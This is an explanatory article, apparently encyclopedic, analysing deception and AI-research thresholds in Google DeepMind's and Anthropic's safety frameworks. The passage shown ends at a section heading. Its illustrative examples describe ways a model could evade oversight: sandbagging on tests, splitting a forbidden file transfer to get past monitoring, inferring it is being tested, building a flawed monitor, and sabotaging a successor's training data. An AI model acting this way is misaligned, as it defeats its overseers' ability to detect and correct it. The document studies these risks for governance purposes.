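# Capability thresholds for deception and AI research in frontier safety frameworks

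## What the thresholds are for and what to ask of each one

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer states in advance which abilities of its most advanced ("frontier") models would call for stronger safeguards, how it will test for those abilities, and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a framework calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

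Many thresholds concern how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others concern how a model could weaken its own developer's control over AI. A deception threshold is one defined wholly or partly by a model's ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. An AI research threshold is one defined by a model's ability to automate or accelerate AI research and development (AI R&D, or ML R&D at Google DeepMind). These names are not standard, and developers use their own. In METR's comparison, six of the twelve companies covered AI research, while only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control as a risk.

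### How the if-then logic runs

In the first version of its framework, since replaced, Google DeepMind (2024) started with a type of harm and traced the main paths by which a model could cause it. It then identified the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. That set became the threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", each with a pass condition that flags when a model may reach the threshold before the next round of testing. The pass condition is therefore set below the threshold, and the gap between them is a safety buffer. The company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation that goes into training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The buffer has to be larger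 than the progress models make between two rounds. If progress becomes twice as fast, three months use up twice as much of the buffer, so a model that speeds up AI research also makes the buffers for every other threshold in the framework more likely to be too small.

A model that passes the warning tests triggers a response plan. Google DeepMind named security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment measures such as filters against misuse. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise warning tests.

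Thresholds can also require a response at different stages. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for systems at the "High" level, and also during development for systems at the "Critical" level. This timing matters a good deal for deception and AI research, because a model can sabotage or accelerate its developer's work without ever being released.

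Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with a framework that had thresholds for AI research but left misaligned AI to future work. It issued revisions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. At the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic made its largest revision, version 3.0, in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest by November.

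### The abilities in question

Six terms recur in the frameworks and in arguments about them. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to one example, such as a model that writes and runs code on an AI company's own servers.

Instrumental reasoning is working out which intermediate steps, such as avoiding correction, would serve a goal. For example, a model with a long job might reason that it couldn't finish if an engineer shut it down halfway. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about one's own deployment or testing. A model might infer from a folder name and some implausibly tidy files that it is being tested. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. A model might do this by splitting a forbidden file transfer into pieces too small to set off the monitoring software.

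In deceptive alignment, a model behaves as its developers wish because doing so serves a different goal, which it conceals. The coding model might do careful, honest work for months because only a trusted model will get access to the servers it wants. METR lists deceptive alignment among the capabilities that some frameworks cover, but the description includes a hidden objective as well as the skill to hide it, and a model could have the skill without the objective.

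Propensity refers to what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. The coding model might manage to disable a log in nine attempts out of ten when a tester asks it to, but never do so unasked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about capability and propensity, and each claim needs its own evidence. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The other is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely.

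AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research with less and less human help. A coding model might, for example, propose a change to a training method, run the experiment overnight and write up the result. Partial automation can still have large effects. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic in 2026 and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found human researchers still in control and using AI mostly as a research assistant. Even so, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

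### Why developers worry, and why the order matters

Deception worries developers because it weakens the tests that the other thresholds depend on. A model that recognises a test can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so that a dangerous ability looks absent. A model that is stealthy enough can also work against its developer in ordinary use, for instance by leaving a flaw in the security code it writes.

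The worry about AI research is speed. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that fully automating it could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach abilities beyond those in its other thresholds. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase," in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. If progress accelerates, safeguards that take a year to build may be ready a model generation too late.

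The order in which models gain the two abilities matters because AI research includes safety research. If models become useful researchers before they can deceive their overseers, there might be a period in which they do much of the work of building monitors, searching other models for hidden goals and finding security holes, while people can still catch a model that does the work dishonestly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related claim that AI systems, pointed in the right direction, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. If the ability to deceive comes first, the first models able to build a good monitor would also be able to build one with a gap in it. Developers would have to trust that those models had no tendency to do so, which is hard to measure in models that can deceive.

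Such a period may be short, for two reasons. First, models that speed up safety research also speed up the rest of AI research. If useful research and successful deception are twelve months apart at the old pace, doubling the pace reduces the gap to six. A developer can slow this down by waiting before it uses new models for AI research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of this kind, whereas Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Second, the abilities overlap. Planning over many steps and knowing how a laboratory trains and tests its models are as useful for evading oversight as for research.

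A developer may set its AI research threshold far above the level needed for useful safety research, or its deception threshold far below the level needed to defeat the oversight in place. In either case, the order in which models cross the two thresholds is weak evidence of whether the useful period exists, and readers also need to know what each threshold measures.

### Six questions to ask of a threshold

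1. What does the developer judge: a model, a system, or the use of AI in a company? A system is a model together with its tools and the software around it. The categories can mix, as in Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for models that could speed up a leading laboratory "if deployed widely", where the verdict on a model depends on a guess about an organisation.

2. Does the threshold concern an ability, a tendency or an outcome? Testers look for an ability through elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. For a tendency they need to see what the model does when nobody pushes it. An outcome, such as faster AI progress, can have causes other than AI, so someone has to apportion the credit. METR did this at Anthropic by ruling out faster growth in training compute and attributing most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. The European Union's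 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires risk tiers that signatories define by capabilities, and permits them to add propensities.

3. Relative to what baseline? "Twice as fast" means little without a starting period. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025, when researchers already had AI coding assistants, and a comparison with research wholly without AI could give a different number. For deception the baseline is the oversight in place. A model that slips past a simple log may fail against a second model that reads everything it writes.

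4. Under which burden of proof? A developer may count a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out a crossing, or only when it has shown one. The same ambiguous test result can lead to opposite verdicts under these two rules.

5. On what evidence? Leading indicators, such as test scores, appear before an effect, and lagging indicators, such as faster AI progress, only after it. Different evidence can also give wildly different numbers. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Both could be accurate, since a researcher who finishes tasks sooner still waits for computing power and may be finishing tasks of little value. It also matters who can check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration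 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative.

6. What does crossing require? The answer can be a halt, stronger security or a published explanation. Anthropic once committed itself to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the company dropped that commitment in February 2026; reaching its AI research threshold now obliges it to pursue safety goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. Part of Anthropic's own justification was that costly consequences had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. A cheaper response removes some of that incentive, at the price of making the declaration matter less.

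### Three meanings of "crossed first"

A claim that models crossed one threshold before another can mean that the ability existed first, that tests showed it first, or that the developer declared it first. These events can be months apart. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and designated it Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the change to further evidence and additional evaluations.

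Anthropic's AI research threshold was a less clear case that autumn. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of that. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. So specialists could not settle when the condition was first met, even in hindsight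 and with access to private data.

The tests in November also did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, and its confidence interval extends well above and below that. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

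According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote on 9 November in the documentation for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. But if a developer may declare a threshold met based on what it expects, it can do so before any test has shown that the threshold was met, and conceivably before the ability exists.

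Deception thresholds are prone to the opposite error, being declared crossed too late. A model that is good at hiding its abilities will tend to hide them from tests, so it may be able to deceive long before anyone demonstrates it. Suppose one model became able to evade oversight in March, and another became able to double the pace of research in June. The developer might declare the research threshold crossed in May, based on a forecast, and discover the deception only in December. Its public record would then show research automation first, and would wrongly suggest a period of trustworthy AI safety research.

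## Google DeepMind: a stealth threshold placed below the research thresholds

To avoid declaring too late that a model has crossed a deception threshold, a developer can set the threshold low and count unresolved doubt as a crossing. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, does both. It was still the newest version on the company's list in July, and in October the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still had chapters on the same levels.

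The framework puts risks from AI research and from misalignment in a single category with three thresholds. The lowest is the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL). The other two are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), ML R&D acceleration level 1 and ML R&D automation level 1. A TCL is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm, and a CCL is the equivalent for severe harm. Google DeepMind does not define where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

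Google DeepMind explicitly ranks the TCL below the CCLs. The TCL is "a baseline level of model capability above which misalignment risks may begin to arise", while the CCLs are "higher capability levels" at which risks from misalignment, misuse and wider social effects may become severe.

In the framework's chemical and biological thresholds, the TCL and the CCL describe the same kind of help to attackers, and the CCL is higher because the resulting harm is greater. Stealth and research skill are different abilities, and a model might double the pace of research while being very bad at hiding anything. Placing stealth below research therefore ranks the two by expected harm, and it doesn't imply that models will gain the abilities in that order. It also means that a model can't reach a CCL through stealth alone, however stealthy it becomes.

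### The stealth threshold, clause by clause

A model reaches the TCL when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The definition requires a model to have both awareness and stealth, and both must result from reasoning about intermediate steps. A coding model that works out when a human reviews its changes, but can't hide a change from that reviewer, has awareness without stealth. A model that happens to write code too tangled for reviewers to follow has something like stealth, but it didn't come from reasoning about intermediate steps. The definition doesn't quantify "enough" awareness and stealth, because the amount depends on the harm named at the end of the sentence.

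Google DeepMind judges whether a model has reached the TCL "absent additional mitigations", so adding good defences does not bring a model back below it. But the company does not list the defences it counts as already present, or the "basic oversight mechanisms" against which it measures stealth. Suppose it keeps simple activity logs and then adds a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers). If the monitor counts as an additional mitigation, a model that can beat the logs but not the monitor has reached the TCL. Once such monitors count as basic, the same model might fall back below the TCL without having changed.

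The phrase "cannot rule out" means that testers must show a model is below the threshold, so weak tests count against the model. If testers notice that a model recognises their tests, they have reason to distrust a reassuring result, and that doubt is enough to put the model over the threshold. The rule does not protect against a model that hides its awareness so well that nobody doubts the result.

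thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google DeepMind's October summary, in which the company says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several levels, including the stealth TCL. The TCL is already defined by a danger the company cannot rule out, so a reader can't tell from the summary whether Google DeepMind counts the TCL as reached.

The framework does not define the last clause, "significantly undermining human control". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement of version 3.0, came closest to a definition when it described models that "might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". The clause covers undermining by the model itself, not by a person who uses a model to evade oversight. It does not require a hidden goal or any tendency to resist control. Significantly undermined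 human control is also an odd entry on the list of less-than-severe harms. Google DeepMind may rate it lower because the event is only a possibility at this level or because the damage would be limited, but it does not explain which.

### The research thresholds, clause by clause

A model reaches acceleration level 1 when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. Because this definition depends on a past outcome, an unused model can't meet it, however capable it is, and a heavily used model meets it only once progress has sped up. That fits awkwardly with the company's general account of a CCL as the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm.

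"Substantially" has no number, "historical" has no dates and "AI progress" has no unit. "AI progress" could also mean progress at Google or across the whole field. The choice of dates alone can change whether an acceleration counts as substantial. For example, if progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024 and at 1.5 units a year afterwards, a new pace of 2 units a year would be double the earlier rate but a third faster than the later one.

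Evaluators also have to show that AI caused the change and that a particular model was responsible. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come much more from systems of models built into workflows than from any single model. If a dozen models each do part of the work, perhaps none of them has accelerated AI development as defined. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon addresses this by assessing the company as well as the model. In the section heading, it reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D.

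A model reaches Automation level 1 when it could fully replace "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost, even if it has not actually replaced anyone. "Any team" could mean every team, including the hardest to replace, or just at least one, which could be the easiest. Models may meet the looser reading years before the stricter one. The stricter reading fits better with the company's fear of a rapid leap past its other CCLs, because a model that could replace only one narrow team would probably not make such a leap possible.

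The definition doesn't cover safety teams, so a model that could do all of Google's alignment research but not its capabilities research would remain below the threshold. Because the threshold also has a cost condition, a model could cross it without becoming more capable. A model that does a team's work for three times the team's budget is below the threshold, but would reach it if the price of computation fell by two-thirds.

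Neither research definition contains "cannot rule out". If the evidence about stealth and about research were equally unclear, a literal reader would find the TCL crossed but not the CCLs, so some of the distance between the thresholds comes from the treatment of doubt rather than from ability. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the summary that thezvi quotes also applies "cannot rule out" to the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons, although their definitions don't contain it.

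The company may also use different evidence for the research CCLs. For misuse, it has to assume that attackers will work harder than its own testers to draw out what a model can do. It does not expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge the research CCLs partly by how much AI has sped up its own work. This is reasonable, and it is hard to think of another workable test for acceleration. But deciding whether a model has reached these CCLs then depends on evidence that appears only after the speedup has happened and that outsiders mostly can't see.

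### What each threshold triggers

Only the critical capability levels (CCLs) have alert thresholds, which give early warning and replaced the 2024 pass conditions. Google DeepMind may now base these thresholds on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. If a model reaches an alert threshold but is found to be far from the CCL and to pose acceptable risk, the response plan may include updating the threshold. For acceleration level 1, protection depends mostly on the alert threshold, because a model can't meet the CCL's definition until the acceleration has happened.

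Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations for the TCL but sets no such marker, and the framework does not require a response plan for stealth before a model reaches the TCL. One could defend the lack of a marker by arguing that a "cannot rule out" threshold already includes a margin of safety.

| | Stealth TCL | Acceleration level 1 | Automation level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at this level | Significant | Severe | Severe |
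| Alert threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment | Periodic residual risk assessments | Residual risk assessment with a safety case | Residual risk assessment with a safety case |
| Recommended security | No set level, only "adequate" | Level 3 | Level 4 |

A residual risk assessment estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. At the TCL, it may include the model's tendencies, its abilities and the company's defences, and it must cover high-risk uses inside Google. If too much risk remains, the company adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. At a CCL, the company must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

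Google DeepMind can also accept the risk more easily at the TCL than at the research CCLs. It can do so if its safeguards suffice, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that significant harm would require. A model can thus reach the TCL on ability and be cleared on tendency alone. For the research CCLs, tendencies are one consideration in judging whether safeguards are good enough, and the framework offers no separate way to accept the risk. Clearing models on tendency alone looks like the weakest part of the TCL, because the models it applies to might be able to mislead whoever measures their tendencies.

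The security levels come from RAND, a research organisation, and grade the protection of model weights by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 4, the highest that Google DeepMind recommends for any of its CCLs, may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. The company recommends only level 3 for the acceleration CCL because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems, which would make stolen weights less valuable. Both levels are recommendations to the whole industry. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security if it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere, or if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

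For all three thresholds, Google DeepMind's review of safeguards covers external releases and "high-risk internal deployments". Its examples of the latter include automating ML R&D and building internal security infrastructure. Further development does not have to wait for the review. The only fixed deadline for a full capability assessment is a new model's first external release, and the company may exempt small, low-risk releases. A model could therefore work inside Google for months before anyone had to determine whether it had reached a level that calls for a review of that work. Google DeepMind does plan to manage risk throughout development, but "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to its own judgement.

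### How the thresholds changed

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had no deception threshold. Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced two CCLs for "deceptive alignment", which Google DeepMind (2025) used more broadly than usual to mean the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 had almost the same wording as today's TCL. The only substantive difference, a slight one, is that a model then had to "work out" the details of its deployment and now has to "discover" them. Level 2 described a model so capable that the company could not detect or rule out a serious loss of control even while monitoring its outputs, including its reasoning scratchpads.

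The two levels corresponded to two successive safety arguments. In *Evaluating and Monitoring for AI Scheming*, Google DeepMind researchers planned to test whether models had the abilities needed for scheming, and to monitor the chain of thought of those that did. A developer would first argue that its model could not substantially undermine human control. If that argument failed, the developer would rely on an automated monitor that had passed a "control evaluation", in which testers check whether the safeguards catch malicious behaviour. If this second argument also failed, the model had reached Level 2. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it did not yet know how likely such abilities were to arise. It did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term if models became still better at instrumental reasoning.

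That September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept both levels but described them as illustrative, with no security recommendations or rules for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 turned Level 1 into the TCL and dropped Level 2. Its change log mentions the merger of misalignment with ML R&D but does not explain what happened to Level 2. Without Level 2, no threshold marks the point at which monitoring stops working. The company may still consider the chance that a model gets around its safeguards, but as one factor among several in a residual risk assessment.

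The change gave Level 1 a process with consequences, which it had previously lacked, but also lowered its risk rating. Google DeepMind once treated this ability as a sign of heightened risk of severe harm. It now treats the same ability as a sign of risk of significant harm only, and has not published a reason for the lower rating. The standard of argument is also weaker. Version 2.0 proposed that future safety cases should hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", whereas version 3.1 lets the company clear a model at the TCL on the grounds that it probably isn't trying to undermine control.

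The research thresholds go back to the first version, and they did once have numbers.

| Version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, e.g. by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Whole AI R&D pipeline, at a fraction of human labour costs |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress | Whole AI R&D pipeline, at a cost competitive with people using AI tools |
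| 3.0 (September 2025) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team improving AI capabilities, at comparable total cost |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The change from tripling algorithmic progress to doubling AI progress did not necessarily lower the threshold, because algorithmic progress is only one source of AI progress, alongside growth in computing power. If each contributed half, tripling algorithmic progress alone would double the total. Version 3.0 made larger changes by removing the number, the dates and the word "can". Under version 2.0, good evidence that a model could double the pace of progress would have been enough, while under the present wording the acceleration has to have occurred. The automation threshold became easier to reach on cost, because a model now only has to match the human budget rather than heavily undercut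 it.

Google DeepMind also became less specific about pausing. In 2024, it named a pause as one response if safeguards were not ready. In version 2.0, a pause became something that a response plan "may involve". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a pause, although they still make external release and risky internal use conditional on an acceptable level of risk.

### The company's reasons and outside criticism

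Flynn and colleagues presented the CCLs in version 3.0 as sharper definitions, meant to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. This is hard to accept for the acceleration CCL, because "substantially" is less precise than "2x", at least for outside readers who want to check whether a model has reached the threshold.

Google DeepMind has better reasons for attaching misalignment to the research thresholds. Models at that level have more potential for undirected action, and developers are likely to build them into AI development and deployment, where a misaligned model could do a lot of damage. Version 3.0 adds that research ability may itself indicate a greater ability to undermine human control. If the two abilities do rise together, a separate CCL for extreme stealth would add little, though the research thresholds would still not cover an extremely stealthy model with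 mediocre research skills. In a note added to the announcement in April 2026, the company explains that the TCLs should help it find and evaluate "potential less extreme risks sooner".

The most detailed outside criticism comes from *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that a member of the research group GovAI wrote in a personal capacity. The reviewer called the stealth definition "notably vague" and could not tell which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached the threshold, although this was arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google DeepMind researchers have published tests for stealth and situational awareness, but the framework does not commit the company to using them or to any pass mark.

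The same reviewer found that the new governance section lacked detail. The section does not identify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and the company promises to involve outside experts only "as needed". These omissions matter more for the stealth TCL than for a threshold with a numerical score, because applying a rule about what "we" cannot rule out depends on who makes that judgment. The reviewer still considered version 3.1 an improvement overall, mainly because the TCLs require the company to manage some risks before they become severe.

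thezvi objected to the way the Gemini 4 Argon report sets out the thresholds, in a table he called "very sloppy and confusing", and to a wider drift among developers towards holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then decides how the whole picture looks. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The practical decisions of the three major laboratories had seemed reasonable to him so far, but none of the three, in his view, was willing to commit itself to anything.

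## Anthropic: a sabotage threshold based on access and a research threshold based on replacement or speed

Google DeepMind's stealth threshold depends on what a model could do before the company adds safeguards, while Anthropic's nearest equivalent also depends on where people use the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version in November, lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", is a deception threshold because the sabotage it describes would normally have to go unnoticed. The fourth is "Automated R&D in key domains".

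The six questions have these short answers for the last two:

| Question | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Automated R&D |
|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic judge? | AI systems together with their use and access | Its models as a group, or the pace of AI progress |
| Ability, tendency or outcome? | Ability combined with opportunity | Ability, or an observed or expected outcome |
| Baseline | Not stated | Cost of its research staff, or progress without much help from AI |
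| Burden of proof | Serious sabotage is plausible | Anthropic determines that the threshold is met |
| Evidence | Abilities, tendencies, monitoring and use | Abilities, measured trends and forecasts |
| What crossing requires of Anthropic | An account in its Risk Reports | Security, monitoring and alignment work, with externally reviewed Risk Reports |

### Crossing the sabotage threshold through wider use

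An AI system reaches the sabotage threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Anthropic does not define "moderate", but a system with more access needs less skill to do the same harm. A system that selects training data for its successor might do lasting damage with one well-placed change among thousands. A system that only answers questions in a chat window would need far more skill to do as much harm.

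Suppose Anthropic finishes a coding model in January and never retrains it. At first, twenty engineers try it on isolated machines. By June, it reviews most of the code for training runs, helps choose the next model's data and summarises that model's safety tests. It would still score the same on any test of its ability to hide things. But Anthropic now relies on it, and gives it access, to the degree the threshold requires, so it may have crossed the threshold through wider use alone. Withdrawing that access could bring it back below the threshold, and two companies with identical copies of the model could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

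Basing the threshold on access makes sense, since a saboteur needs an opportunity as well as skill. But it also means that outside testers who have only the model can't apply the definition, because they don't know what the model can reach or how often staff accept its work unread. Anthropic itself may find this harder to track over time. According to Zinner, the company warns in its draft prospectus that as it uses its Claude models to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

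Wider use of a model also has no launch date to prompt testing. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated R&D, than any model it has already analysed publicly. Because that rule compares models with each other, it does not clearly cover a new use of an existing model, which might not be analysed until the next regular report.

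The definition covers what a system could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so it includes both a model that a malicious employee has secretly retrained and one that picked up a bad goal by accident. It does not require evidence that the model has such a goal. A model's tendencies matter later, when the developer argues that the risk is acceptable.

The word "irreversibly" makes this a threshold for deception. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. Engineers who discover within a week that a model has tampered with its successor's training data can discard the successor and start again, but after a year the successor may have trained further models and written the tests used to clear them. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where systems could manipulate both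 the training of later models and the evidence about their safety.

The burden of proof is low, though perhaps a little higher than Google DeepMind's. Sabotage is "plausible" only if there is some positive reason to think it could succeed, whereas "cannot rule out" can apply simply because nobody has run a good test.

For the industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on the systems' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on code review, restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether models can commit unnoticed sabotage, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

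Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For its own systems at this threshold, it plans only to describe in its Risk Reports their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. Every Risk Report must already cover this threat, so crossing the threshold adds almost nothing to the company's duties.

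### Replacing the whole research staff

Anthropic's research threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples include energy, robotics and weapons development. But for now it tests only for AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also quickly lead to the dangers posed by progress in the other fields.

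Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could fully substitute for all of its Research Scientists and Research Engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $500 million a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $2.5 billion a year would qualify. Google DeepMind's automation threshold requires roughly equal cost.

Several models may qualify together, and Anthropic does not have to replace anyone for the condition to hold. But because the condition covers the "entire set", models that could do 95% of the jobs would not meet it, however much they had changed the company. The condition also appears to include scientists and engineers who work on safety, whom Google DeepMind's definition leaves out.

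According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Models would very probably speed up research a great deal before they could replace all of them, so Anthropic is likely to meet the threshold through speed rather than replacement.

### Doubling the pace of progress

The second route is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the usual rate. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

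Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply because more efficient algorithms get more out of each unit of compute, so the effective scale-up for the year is 3 × 3 = 9x. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81x. Doubling the 9x to 18x would equal only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress (log 18 divided by log 9).

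Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress, because Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the output rate. Its own example can show how large the gap might be. If researchers become twice as productive and algorithms therefore improve at twice the old rate, they improve by 9x a year. If compute still grows only threefold, the total gain is 27x, which equals one and a half years of ordinary progress.

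| Growth in compute | Gain in algorithms | Effective scale-up | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 9x | 1 |
| 3x | 9x | 27x | 1.5 |
| 3x | 27x | 81x | 2 |
| 27x | 3x | 81x | 2 |

To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, researchers would have to improve algorithms three times as fast as before. Even the 27x figure is generous, since it ignores the time researchers spend waiting for compute. The last row reaches 81x through compute alone, so it would normally fail the requirement that automation be a plausible cause.

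Progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models. Anthropic added the second baseline in July 2026 to settle the case where AI makes up for a decline in other sources of progress. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year without AI, would now run at 5 without it, and stays at 10 with it. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because AI might continue only to offset the slowdown.

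That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace. But it makes the threshold a poor measure of dependence on AI. In the example, AI is responsible for half of all progress, and the company might be unable to do without it.

The second baseline can also move. Zinner quotes the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If the faster pace lasted long enough, it becomes the baseline to double. For example, if progress was 10 units a year before the speed-up and 14 during it, the threshold would rise from 20 units a year to 28. A judgement about what caused past progress therefore affects how much future progress the threshold requires.

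The change took effect a week before the date of the disputed July models. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for those models, so even a slightly easier test might have changed the verdict. Anthropic had also made another part of the threshold stricter by requiring, since July, that further acceleration seem "likely". In April, it was enough that the trend "could" lead to it.

The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic can act before a speed-up shows in benchmark scores. The company has reason to want this, having warned in its first prospectus, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

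However, outsiders can't check the result. When Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, it did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

### Deception at the research threshold

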